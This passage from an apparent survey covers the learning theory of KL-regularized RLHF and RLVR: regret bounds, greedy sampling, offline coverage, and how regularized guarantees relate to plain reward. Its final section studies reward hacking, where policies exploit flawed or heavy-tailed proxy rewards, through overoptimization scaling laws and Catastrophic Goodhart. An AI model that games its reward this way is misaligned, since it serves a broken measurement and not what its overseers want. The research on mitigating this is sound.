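Sample complexity concerns only the final policy. If the learner serves users while it learns, the loss in every round matters, so the natural measure is regularized regret summed over T rounds. The squared error matters even more here. Over a million rounds, losses of about 1/√t in round t add up to about 2,000, while losses of about 1/t add up to about 14, because the second sum grows only with the logarithm of T.

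The 2025 paper gets this rate without a coverage condition by using optimism, a standard idea from bandit theory. In each round the learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response. The bonus is large where candidate functions that fit the past data still disagree. With high probability the inflated estimate is then at least as high as the true reward everywhere, so Δ is never negative.

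Along the path from π* to π̂, the mean squared error E_{π_s}[Δ²] is largest at π̂, the policy that the learner is about to use. This is because its derivative along the path is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ, which cannot be negative when Δ is never negative. The learner collects its data from π̂, so it will soon observe any response on which it could lose much. The sum of the squared bonuses over all rounds is limited by the *eluder dimension* d, which measures how often a learner that fits the old data can still be wrong about new data. The total regret is of order η d log(NT). In the simplest setting, with K responses and no prompts, Ji and colleagues obtain regret of about ηK log² T, though the regret grows as √T again as the penalty weakens.

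Zhao and colleagues extended the result to tasks with H successive decisions. Their proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one step by step, which reduces each replacement to the one-step problem. This introduces a factor of H², or 2,500 for an agent that takes 50 steps, which they leave for future work to remove.

### Exploration without a bonus

Such bonuses are hard to compute for neural networks, and the usual training recipes omit them and sample from the current policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that under the KL penalty a learner does not need the bonus and can follow its current estimate.

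A learner that greedily maximizes plain reward can stop giving a good response after a few unlucky observations make it look bad, and then nothing corrects the mistake. The penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form multiplies each reference probability by a number between 1 and e^η, then divides by a normalizer in the same range, so every candidate optimum gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At β = 1, the rare correct answer C, which the reference gives 1% of the time, never falls below 0.37%, however badly the learner misestimates its reward. In 10,000 rounds it comes up about 37 times or more.

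The same bound also applies to π_mid. No two policies in this family assign any response probabilities that differ by more than a factor of e^(2η), so data from any of them give information about the error under all the others. In the online algorithm, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference, observes which is preferred, and fits a model to these preferences. In the main statement, the regret is of order e^η d log(NT). The result also covers preferences that no reward function can represent, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two penalized policies, and it has the usual closed form with the reward replaced by the probability of winning against the equilibrium policy.

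*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the bound. It compares π_mid with each of the t − 1 policies that the learner used before round t. Least squares keeps the total squared error over those policies below a constant times log(NT), so their average squared error is at most of order log(NT)/(t − 1). The squared error under π_mid is at most e^(2η) times this average. Summing over rounds gives a regret bound of order η e^(2η) log T log(NT). This is smaller than the bonus method's bound when e^(2η) log T is smaller than d, which can happen when the penalty is strong and the class of reward functions is rich.

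The two teams' simulations give conflicting results on which method is better under a strong penalty. Wu and colleagues, using preference feedback with η = 1 and six responses, found slightly more regret with greedy sampling than with the optimistic methods. Wang and colleagues used direct rewards, with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 over runs of 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the bonus method for small and moderate η, but higher regret when η was large. The studies differed in the type of feedback and the size of the bonus, and either difference could explain the conflict. Both simulated problems are also far smaller than choosing a paragraph of text.

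The greedy sampling result is the closest of these to what engineers do, and it gives defenders of the objective an attractive explanation for why training works without deliberate exploration, which is that the penalty keeps the policy random. However, the guarantee is useful only for strong penalties, because the factor e^(2η) is about 7 at β = 1 but about 500 million at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues list this exponential factor as a limitation and do not know whether it is necessary.

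### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of responses and rewards and cannot collect more. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, assume that the data come from the reference policy. Their algorithm subtracts the bonus from the estimated reward, whereas an optimistic algorithm adds it. This ensures that Δ is never positive, so the covariance of Δ² and Δ is never positive either, and the mean squared error is largest at the start of the path, under π*. The data therefore need to cover only the responses that the optimal policy gives, a condition called *single-policy coverage*, whereas the 2024 analysis needed coverage of every response. About η D*²/ε samples suffice, where D*² is the earlier coverage measure averaged over the responses of π*.

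They also showed that this sample requirement cannot always be a separate added term, as it is in the two-stage online algorithm. Let C* be the largest ratio between a response's probability under π* and under the reference. On some problems, any offline algorithm needs on the order of C* η/ε samples when ε is small. In the example with three answers, C* is about 10 at β = 0.1, because the optimal policy gives each correct answer about ten times as often as the reference does. For a prompt that the reference solves once in ten thousand attempts, C* is nearly 6,900. Offline algorithms need more samples for such a prompt because a dataset of a few thousand attempts will often contain no correct answer.

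A result in the same paper weakens the argument that the KL penalty is justified by its fast learning rate. If the penalty uses a divergence with stronger curvature, such as chi-squared, the learner reaches the η/ε rate with neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. The authors explain that such a penalty keeps both the optimal policy and the learned one closer to the reference. Judged by learning speed alone, chi-squared is therefore better than KL, and an infinite β is better still, since the reference is then optimal and the learner needs no data. A fast rate makes an objective convenient to learn but doesn't show that it describes a good model. Xiong and colleagues' argument about variety and fidelity is more relevant to that question.

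*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies regularization with the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the divergence. The forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. The optimal policy under this regularization is β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, this policy gives the wrong answer about 9% of the time, compared with 0.04% under the reverse KL.

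The earlier proof does not carry over, because pessimism no longer determines whether the error rises or falls along the path from π* to π̂. The authors avoid the path by writing the regret as an exact function of π̂(y)/π*(y) and bounding it with an inequality from convex analysis. This again leaves a squared error weighted towards the responses of π*. About η C* D*²/ε samples suffice, whereas the best earlier bound scaled as 1/ε². A lower bound confirms that the dependence on η and ε is tight, but the authors do not know whether the dependence on coverage is also tight. The fast rate is therefore not limited to the reverse KL, although each penalty has so far needed its own proof.

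### What the theorems assume

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the factor log N.

| Result | How the learner gets data | Guarantee | What the reference must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 2023 | Online, with exploration | d²/ε² samples | No added condition |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Two batches | η²D² + η/ε samples | All responses |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Online, with a bonus | Regret η d | No added condition |
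| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Online, greedy | Regret e^η d | No added condition |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Online, greedy | Regret η e^(2η) | No added condition |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025, offline | Fixed dataset | η D*²/ε samples | Responses of π* |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026, forward KL | Fixed dataset | η C* D*²/ε samples | Responses of π* |

All of these theorems assume *realizability*, meaning that the true reward function (or, for general preferences, the true preference function) is among the candidates. This is doubtful in RLHF, where the candidates are the functions that a reward network can represent and the true function describes what people want. Xiong and colleagues write that reward models contain bias and approximation error, and the 2026 paper on forward KL leaves misspecified rewards to future work. In RLVR the program's output is the reward by definition, so this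 kind of error does not arise. But PPO and GRPO update the policy directly from the scores of sampled responses, without fitting a reward function to all possible responses, so the step from least squares to a good policy has no exact counterpart in the training run.

The factor log N is small for a short list of candidates but enormous for a neural network. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so log N can be as large as 78 billion. This count is crude, and the effective number of distinct functions may be much smaller. Still, the theorems alone cannot explain why real models improve after tens of thousands of samples.

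Coverage is a problem mainly for the 2024 theorem. Xiong and colleagues say uniform coverage of prompts and responses is extremely hard to achieve, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Zhao and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2024 paper, say that paper's coverage condition is incompatible with practical RLHF. The single-policy condition is milder. With rewards between 0 and 1, C* is at most e^η, so a real run formally satisfies the condition, but C* may be very large on hard prompts.

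The theorems for all these algorithms also assume exact optimization, meaning that once the learner has r̂, it can sample from the optimal policy for r̂. Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating this step with rejection sampling. If rewards go up to 1, the learner draws a response from the reference, keeps it with probability exp(η(r̂(y) − 1)), and otherwise draws again. This is practical when the reference is often right. For the prompt that the reference solves once in ten thousand attempts, each accepted response takes nearly 6,900 draws on average at β = 0.1, which equals C*. A training run instead takes gradient steps on a network, and these may stop well short of the optimum, as seems to have happened with Skywork-OR1, whose policy stayed near its reference.

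Finally, the theorems assume that β and the reference stay fixed. InstructGPT's constant coefficient fits this assumption, but an adaptive controller does not, and the theorems do not cover a recipe with no KL term. Xiong and colleagues compare their algorithm with a concurrent method that resets the reference to the latest policy in every round, which they say resembles policy-gradient algorithms that optimize the reward without regularization. DeepSeek's engineers also reset R1's reference at intervals. On that reading, R1, which the 2025 paper cites as a success of KL-regularized training, was closer to maximizing plain reward than to approaching the theorems' fixed optimum.

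## What the theory's guarantees imply for plain reward as the penalty shrinks

The fast-rate theorems bound how far a learner's policy is from the regularized optimum π*. Engineers who drop the KL term, or keep only a tiny one, train for plain reward, and π* is not the policy that maximizes plain reward. How useful the theorems are to these engineers depends on how small β is.

### From regularized regret to plain reward

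Let π° be any policy to compare the learner with, such as one that always answers correctly. Plain reward equals regularized value plus the penalty, so for any policy π

E_π°[r] − E_π[r] = J_β(π°) − J_β(π) + β KL(π°‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

No policy has a higher regularized value than π*, and the last term is never positive. Replacing J_β(π°) with J_β(π*) and dropping the last term gives

E_π°[r] − E_π[r] ≤ [J_β(π*) − J_β(π)] + β KL(π°‖π_ref).

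The bracketed term is the regularized regret, which more data can reduce. The other term depends only on β and the comparison policy, so more data does not change it. The same steps work for any nonnegative penalty, including chi-squared.

On the prompt with three answers, with β = 1, a learner that plays π* from the first round has zero regularized regret, but it gives a wrong answer in about 768,000 of a million rounds.

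The plain-reward shortfall is at most ε if the penalty term and the regularized regret are each at most ε/2. The penalty term then requires β = ε / (2 KL(π°‖π_ref)), which makes η proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the regularized regret to ε/2 takes about 2η/ε samples, and substituting for η gives 4 KL(π°‖π_ref)/ε², so the number of samples again grows as 1/ε².

If the reference is correct with probability p, the nearest policy that is always correct has a divergence from it of log(1/p), which is 2.3 when p = 0.1. For ε = 0.01, β must then be about 0.002, and the learner needs about 92,000 samples, compared with 10,000 at the plain 1/ε² rate. Both counts omit common factors. The improvement from 1/ε² to η/ε therefore comes from measuring error on the regularized objective instead of plain reward, and is not evidence that the penalty helps a learner find high-reward responses sooner.

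A guarantee that covers every problem needs β of order ε, even with a sharper inequality. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by Δ. The optimal policy then gives the worse response probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/β)), which lowers expected plain reward by Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/β)). This loss is largest when Δ is about 1.28β, where it is about 0.28β.

With 0/1 rewards the inequality is much too loose, because correct and incorrect responses differ in reward by 1, and the worst-case gap of 1.28β cannot occur at small β. The optimal policy's error rate is at most exp(−1/β)(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.1, a β of about 0.15 reduces the error rate to 1%. But a gap of 1 makes the unpenalized problem easy too, since one run of the checker shows whether a response is correct. The worst case matters more for learned rewards, where two responses can have nearly equal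 scores.

### Where logarithmic regret ends

Ji and colleagues worked out how regularized regret changes with β in a multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees a noisy reward for it. When η is below √(T/K), the regularized regret of their bonus-based algorithm over T rounds is of order ηK log² T. When η is above √(T/K), the regret is of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, which is also the rate for a bandit with no penalty. They prove nearly matching lower bounds in both cases, so no algorithm can do much better than these rates.

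With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the boundary is at η ≈ 316, or β ≈ 0.003. This only illustrates the scale, because a language model has far more than ten possible responses. With 10,000 options and the same number of rounds, the boundary moves to β = 0.1. These boundaries also ignore logarithmic factors, and log² T is 191 here. With those factors included and the unknown constants left out, the upper bound for strong penalties at K = 10 is smaller than the one for weak penalties only when β is above about 0.16.

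The boundary depends on which reward differences the learner can detect. If it spreads T rounds evenly over K options, it tries each about T/K times and cannot reliably detect differences below about √(K/T). A difference Δ much smaller than β barely changes the probabilities in π*, so a learner that misses it loses little, on the order of ηΔ². When β is far below √(K/T), however, π* puts nearly all its probability on the better option even when the difference is too small to detect. A learner that cannot identify the better option then loses about √(K/T) per round, or about √(KT) over T rounds.

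The conversion inequality leads to the same boundary. Summed over T rounds, it adds Tβ KL(π°‖π_ref) to the regularized regret. To keep this term on the order of √(KT), the best possible rate for plain reward, β must be at most about √(K/T), which is too small for logarithmic regularized regret.

Ji and colleagues remark that "an algorithm achieving logarithmic KL-regularized regret might not achieve optimal ordinary cumulative regret". They also cite earlier analyses of the plain reward achieved by algorithms that use KL or entropy penalties. Those results do not improve on the 1/ε² limit.

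Their simulations, with four options and a million rounds, show a gradual change. For each η, they varied the reward gap and recorded the highest regret. Without a penalty, regret grew as √T after about the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, and more so when the penalty was stronger.

A fixed dataset has a similar boundary. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) considers S prompts with A possible responses each and n samples from the reference. With C* again as the largest ratio of π* to the reference, the shortfall in regularized value is of order ηSAC*/n when η is below √(n/(SAC*)), and √(SAC*/n) when η is above it. The lower bounds again match up to logarithmic factors. With a million samples, as in the online example, but now with 1,000 prompts, ten responses per prompt and C*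 = 10, the boundary is at β ≈ 0.32.

The hard problems in the weak-penalty regime have several equally good responses. Ji and colleagues therefore also study choosing a best response without a penalty, from data in which all A responses are equally common. If K of them are suboptimal, the unavoidable shortfall is of order K/√(An), and simply picking the response with the highest average reward achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 100 responses and 10,000 samples, K/√(An) is about 0.1 when only one response is optimal and 0.05 when half are. Plain reward is thus somewhat easier to learn from a fixed dataset when many answers are correct, as is common in RLVR.

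### Greedy sampling under a weak penalty

Methods with an exploration bonus fall back to the ordinary √T rate as the penalty weakens. The guarantees for greedy sampling worsen much faster because they contain an exponential factor, which Ji and colleagues list as e^(2η). The table compares this factor with η²K, the number of rounds at which a bandit with ten options enters the logarithmic regime.

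| β | η | Rounds to reach the logarithmic regime, ten options | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100,000 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 4 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

At β = 0.05 the factor is already about 10¹⁷. With rewards between 0 and 1, a greedy learner cannot lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is vacuous for runs shorter than about 10¹⁷ rounds. The main theorem in Wu and colleagues has the smaller factor e^η, which is still 485 million at β = 0.05. Their offline theorem for Bradley–Terry preferences has explicit constants, and it requires more than 10²¹ comparisons at β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Choosing β of order ε to control plain reward would make the required number of comparisons exponential in 1/ε.

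These figures show that the proofs no longer explain why greedy sampling works at β = 0.05, not that it fails there. The proofs also give no explanation at R1's smaller coefficient of 0.001.

### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Another way to connect the theory to reward is to change the measure of success. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, keeps greedy training under a KL penalty but evaluates the response that the fitted reward model ranks first instead of the randomized policy. The gap in true reward between this response and the best one is called *temperature-zero regret*, after the sampling setting at which a model always gives its top choice.

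Under this measure the guarantees are much stronger. With comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε. When the learner collects its own data, the total loss stays below a constant, however many rounds it runs.

The proof requires a *margin*, meaning that every reward function the learner might fit scores one response above all others by at least a fixed amount on almost every prompt. The set of candidate functions must also be compact (for practical purposes, closed and bounded). A candidate's temperature-zero regret is then either zero or above a fixed threshold. Any candidate above the threshold predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The chance that such a candidate fits n comparisons best therefore falls exponentially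 with n, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

The KL penalty plays no part in the offline result, whose bound does not contain η. The speed comes entirely from the margin. In the online result, the penalty matters only because it keeps the sampling policy near the reference, and weakening it makes the bound much looser. For comparisons between two responses with rewards between −B and B, the bound's constant grows at least as fast as e^(8ηB). At β = 0.05 and B = 1/2, this is more than 10³⁴. The total loss is still bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful for a run of any practical length.

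The margin is a strong assumption. Kang defends it as restricting the theory to cases where the best response is noticeably better to people. But open-ended prompts often have several excellent answers that people can hardly tell apart, and RLVR prompts often have many correct solutions with exactly equal rewards. The theorem as stated excludes exact ties, though they may be harmless, since choosing either of two equally good answers loses nothing. The hard problems that Ji and colleagues construct for weak offline penalties have such ties.

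A more serious difficulty is that the margin must hold for every candidate reward function, including the wrong ones. Suppose two settings of a reward network's weights rank different responses first for the same prompt. If the weights move continuously from one setting to the other, at some point two responses must tie for first, which violates the assumption. A network with continuously adjustable weights can therefore satisfy the assumption only if every setting ranks the same response first for each prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is best. The theorem suits a finite list of well-separated reward functions better than a neural network.

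Kang acknowledges that the simulation has the same limitation. The class of fitted functions includes one that scores every response as zero. Only the true reward has the margin, and Kang obtained it by generating problems with six responses and 20,000 prompts until the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, which happened on the 47th try. On that problem, the temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, at values of β between 1/3 and 1. Quick learning may therefore not depend on every part of the assumption, but the experiment does not test a weak penalty.

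Temperature-zero regret also measures the quality of the reward model more than that of the trained policy. For the three-answer prompt at β = 1, a perfect reward model has no temperature-zero regret, but the policy trained on it is wrong 77% of the time. The measure fits systems that generate several responses and use a reward model to pick one, though even these systems can pick only from the responses they have generated.

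### What the base model can find

The sample counts so far assume that the learner can produce any response it wants to test. In practice, a model has to generate a good response before anyone can reward it. Foster and colleagues ask how much generation this takes, counting calls to the model separately from requests for a reward. Coverage is again C*, with the base model as the reference.

They prove that a learner needs good coverage to use little computation, though it can use few rewards without it. In their construction, one hidden response earns a high reward, but the base model almost never gives it. A learner can either search the model's parameters for a setting that favors this response, which takes a number of calls exponential in the number of parameters, or sample from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C* draws. Any algorithm that uses far fewer rewards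 than there are responses needs on the order of min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*) calls on some problem, where d is the number of parameters.

Weakening the penalty increases the computation needed because the optimal policy must succeed more often. For a prompt that the base model solves once in a million attempts, C* is about 21,600 at β = 0.1. The penalty reduces computation there only because the optimal policy is right just 2% of the time. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches certainty and C* approaches one million. For plain reward, the base model's success rate determines how much search is needed, regardless of the guarantees in the learning theorems.

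Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It samples many responses from the base model but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in ways it has not yet explored. The number of rewards it needs scales as d²/(β min(ε, β)), which is d²/(βε), the fast rate, when β is larger than ε, and d²/ε², as in earlier methods, when β equals ε. Controlling plain reward in the worst case requires β of order ε, so the fast rate is not available here either.

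The algorithm explores by filtering samples as it generates them, and changing the training loss to encourage exploration does not achieve the same result. Assuming a standard conjecture about the hardness of satisfiability problems, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that collects rewards only on responses sampled directly from its trained policies can always be efficient in both the number of rewards it collects and its running time. Ordinary online training, which samples passively from the current policy, does worse. On some problems it needs as many rewards as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

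All these results concern models in which a fixed set of features determines the response probabilities, roughly like a network in which only the last layer is trainable. They are also worst-case results, and the authors note evidence that existing base models cover many tasks of interest well. Exploring in smaller steps can also help. If every token in the optimal response is at most twice as likely as under the base model, the whole response can still be 2^H times as likely, where H is its length in tokens. The guarantee for an algorithm that explores partial responses depends on the factor of 2 instead of 2^H, provided that the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form.

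### Reasons for keeping β above zero

Theorists who work with the regularized objective do not usually claim to bound plain reward. Foster and colleagues treat β as "fixed (but potentially small)" and say that a small regularized regret ensures near-optimal reward without too much drift from the base model. They compare β to the gap Δ between the best and second-best options in a bandit, which gives rates of order 1/(Δε). The proofs use β and the gap in similar ways. But the gap is a property of the task and makes the best response easier to identify, whereas engineers choose β, and raising it moves the target towards the reference model. Wu and colleagues defend the regularized problem as closer to practice than pure reward maximization, which is true for training recipes with a substantial penalty.

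*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a reason that does not depend on common practice. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lower that of the others. The basic formula assumes that the responses come from the current policy, but systems often train on responses from an older one. The paper shows that, for a broad family of such updates, π* can be a stationary point in only two ways. One is to weight each response by its probability under π* divided by its probability under the older policy. This ratio is a product over tokens, so it can vary enormously for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the weight is about 21,000.

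The other way needs a KL penalty. The closed form implies that, at the optimum, the penalized reward r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, it is 0.7698 for the wrong answer and both correct ones. If the baseline is the average penalized reward over the sampled responses, every response's penalized reward equals the baseline, so the update is zero whichever policy generated the responses.

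Without the penalty or the weights, training on old data can settle on the wrong response. Suppose the older policy gives three responses with rewards 0.8, 1 and 0, and probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.5. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score per response, the expected push on each score is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.5, which gives 0.15, 0.05 and −0.20. If the data never change, training settles on the response worth 0.8 because it is more common in the data than the response worth 1. This cannot happen with 0/1 rewards, where every response above the average is correct. The problem also matters less when engineers refresh the data often. The argument for a positive β is therefore strongest when rewards are graded and data are stale.

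Some recent theory on RLVR keeps the KL penalty, and some drops it. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) keep β positive even though their rewards are 0 or 1. They study momentum, the averaging of past gradients, in an idealized form of policy gradient. The penalty gives them a unique optimum at finite response scores. Without momentum, each exact step multiplies the distance to that optimum by 1 minus β times the learning rate, and they prove that a suitable amount of momentum speeds up convergence. At β = 0 the factor is 1 and the optimum lies at infinity, so their theorem excludes that case. They then tested the theorem's practical implications by measuring accuracy, and more momentum improved a 32-billion-parameter model by nearly 2 percentage points.

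In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly set β to zero, as DAPO does. They replace the reference penalty with a temporary penalty, of weight τ, on each update's distance from the current policy. If the responses in a sampled group start with equal weights, the best target for one update gives each response a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward. They set τ from the group's reward statistics, such as the standard deviation. For a group of ten with one correct response, the standard deviation is 0.3, and using it as τ raises the correct response's weight from 10% to about 76%. If the network reaches the target exactly, the group's weighted reward always improves unless the policy is already at the target.

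Qu and colleagues also prove that training on plain reward would converge to the maximum expected reward if each update could reweight all possible responses exactly. After t updates, the policy would be proportional to π_0(y) exp(t r(y)/τ), where π_0 is the starting policy. This is the closed form again, with π_0 as the reference and β = τ/t, so in this idealization training without a reference penalty passes through the optimal policies for weaker and weaker penalties. With τ = 1, the policy for the three-answer prompt is right 23% of the time after one update and 99.96% after ten. The result does not establish how many samples this takes, because exact updates reach every response, including those a real run would never draw.

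## The KL term as protection against a flawed reward

Reward alone may be the right goal, but maximizing it can go badly because the reward measured in training is not always the reward people want. On this view, the KL term protects against this mismatch by giving up some measured reward to keep the policy near responses for which the measurement is reliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain the penalty this way in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that the penalty may not improve performance.

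The argument for leaving the KL term out of RLVR assumes that the goal is to maximize the true reward. A learned reward model departs from the true reward, especially on responses unlike those it was fitted to, and a KL penalty protects the policy by keeping it away from such responses. According to the argument, a program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, because whatever it accepts is correct. In RLVR, the penalty would therefore lower the reward with no benefit. This argument would justify DAPO's omission of the term, although the DAPO paper gives a different reason.

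Two claims need testing: that the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward, and that checkable rewards need no such protection. On these grounds, dropping the penalty from RLVR is a mistake only if the penalty does protect and checkers also make errors. If it does not protect, dropping it would not make reward errors more harmful in either RLHF or RLVR.

### Overoptimization of a learned reward

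The standard study of this problem is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

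With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score is back at its starting value when log d = a/b, which is e times the peak's d and therefore about 7.4 times its KL. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak.

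Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalized run followed the same gold-score curve as an unpenalized one but settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalized policy had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size.

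The penalty protects against a flawed reward when it stops the policy near the peak in true reward instead of letting it go past. But it doesn't make the policy's path to that point any safer, and choosing the right coefficient requires knowing where the peak is. InstructGPT's developers found their best coefficient from human ratings, and they could have used the same ratings to decide when to stop an unpenalized run.

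Direct preference optimization shows the same pattern, even though its loss comes from the KL-regularized objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods of this type when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit restricts how much probability can move, but moving even a small amount can do a lot of damage if the measured reward is wrong enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. They show that this damage depends on whether X has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

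Suppose the chance that a reference response has a measured reward above x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, and that the highest rewards are all due to error. Responses with a measured reward above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts. A policy that gives them 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, raises the average measured reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. A policy can get the same increase with less KL by giving responses with even higher rewards less often. If it gives responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average still rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. The true value hardly changes, because 99.999% of the responses are the reference's own.

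Kwa and colleagues prove that this exploit works for any heavy-tailed reward. For any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. In the closed form, Z is infinite at every β, so the regularized value has no maximum. A controller that holds the KL at a fixed level does not help either, because the exploit works with almost no KL.

Training might never find such a policy, and the authors think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of them. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found strings with higher rewards, but the chat model was so unlikely to produce them that giving the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average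 reward by about 0.02. The problem cannot arise when rewards are bounded, as the 0/1 rewards of RLVR are.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, they do no harm. The factor exp(U/β) in the closed form splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so, as long as Z is finite, the optimal policy has the same distribution of true value as if it had been trained on V itself. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if V has no upper bound, the true value then grows without limit as β goes to zero. The penalty is not what prevents harm here, since weakening it only increases the true value.

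Light-tailed errors can still limit gains in true value if they depend on that value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest measured rewards then come almost entirely from cases in that range, so selecting for them never raises the true value above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They conclude that the KL term alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

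### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a chi-squared penalty protects against a flawed reward better than KL does, at least when the learner has only a fixed set of human comparisons. They measure success by reward alone and treat regularization only as a means of achieving higher reward.

Their reasoning starts from what the learner knows. A reward model fitted to the reference's responses has a small average error on those responses. On the responses of another policy π, the error can be larger by a factor of about √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)), where

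χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )².

Chi-squared therefore tracks how far the reward model can be trusted. KL tracks this badly because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while chi-squared in effect averages the ratio itself. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to at most on the order of 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at the same β.

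In the paper's example of this effect, the reference gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset; one is worth 1 and the other 0. A common answer worth 0 has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then mistake the rare answer worth 0 for the one worth 1.

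With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Its true reward is about 0.02, while the untrained reference gets 0.25. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces the frequency of that answer to about 0.5% and raises the true reward to almost 0.50. Increasing β to 0.15 also helps, since the KL policy then gives the safe answer 94% of the time. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues extend the construction to harder problems on which every β fails, because small values let the policy exploit errors and large values keep it too close to the reference.

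Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clipping to keep the result bounded. With β tuned, its plain reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π° by order √(C log N / n), up to factors that depend on the range of rewards. Here N is the number of candidate policies, and C is the average of π°/π_ref over responses drawn from π°. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough, whereas with KL alone the data must cover every policy the learner might end up with. Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm also needs only single-policy coverage under a KL penalty, but its protection comes from the bonus it subtracts from the reward.

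Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared the two losses by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives the percentage that beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
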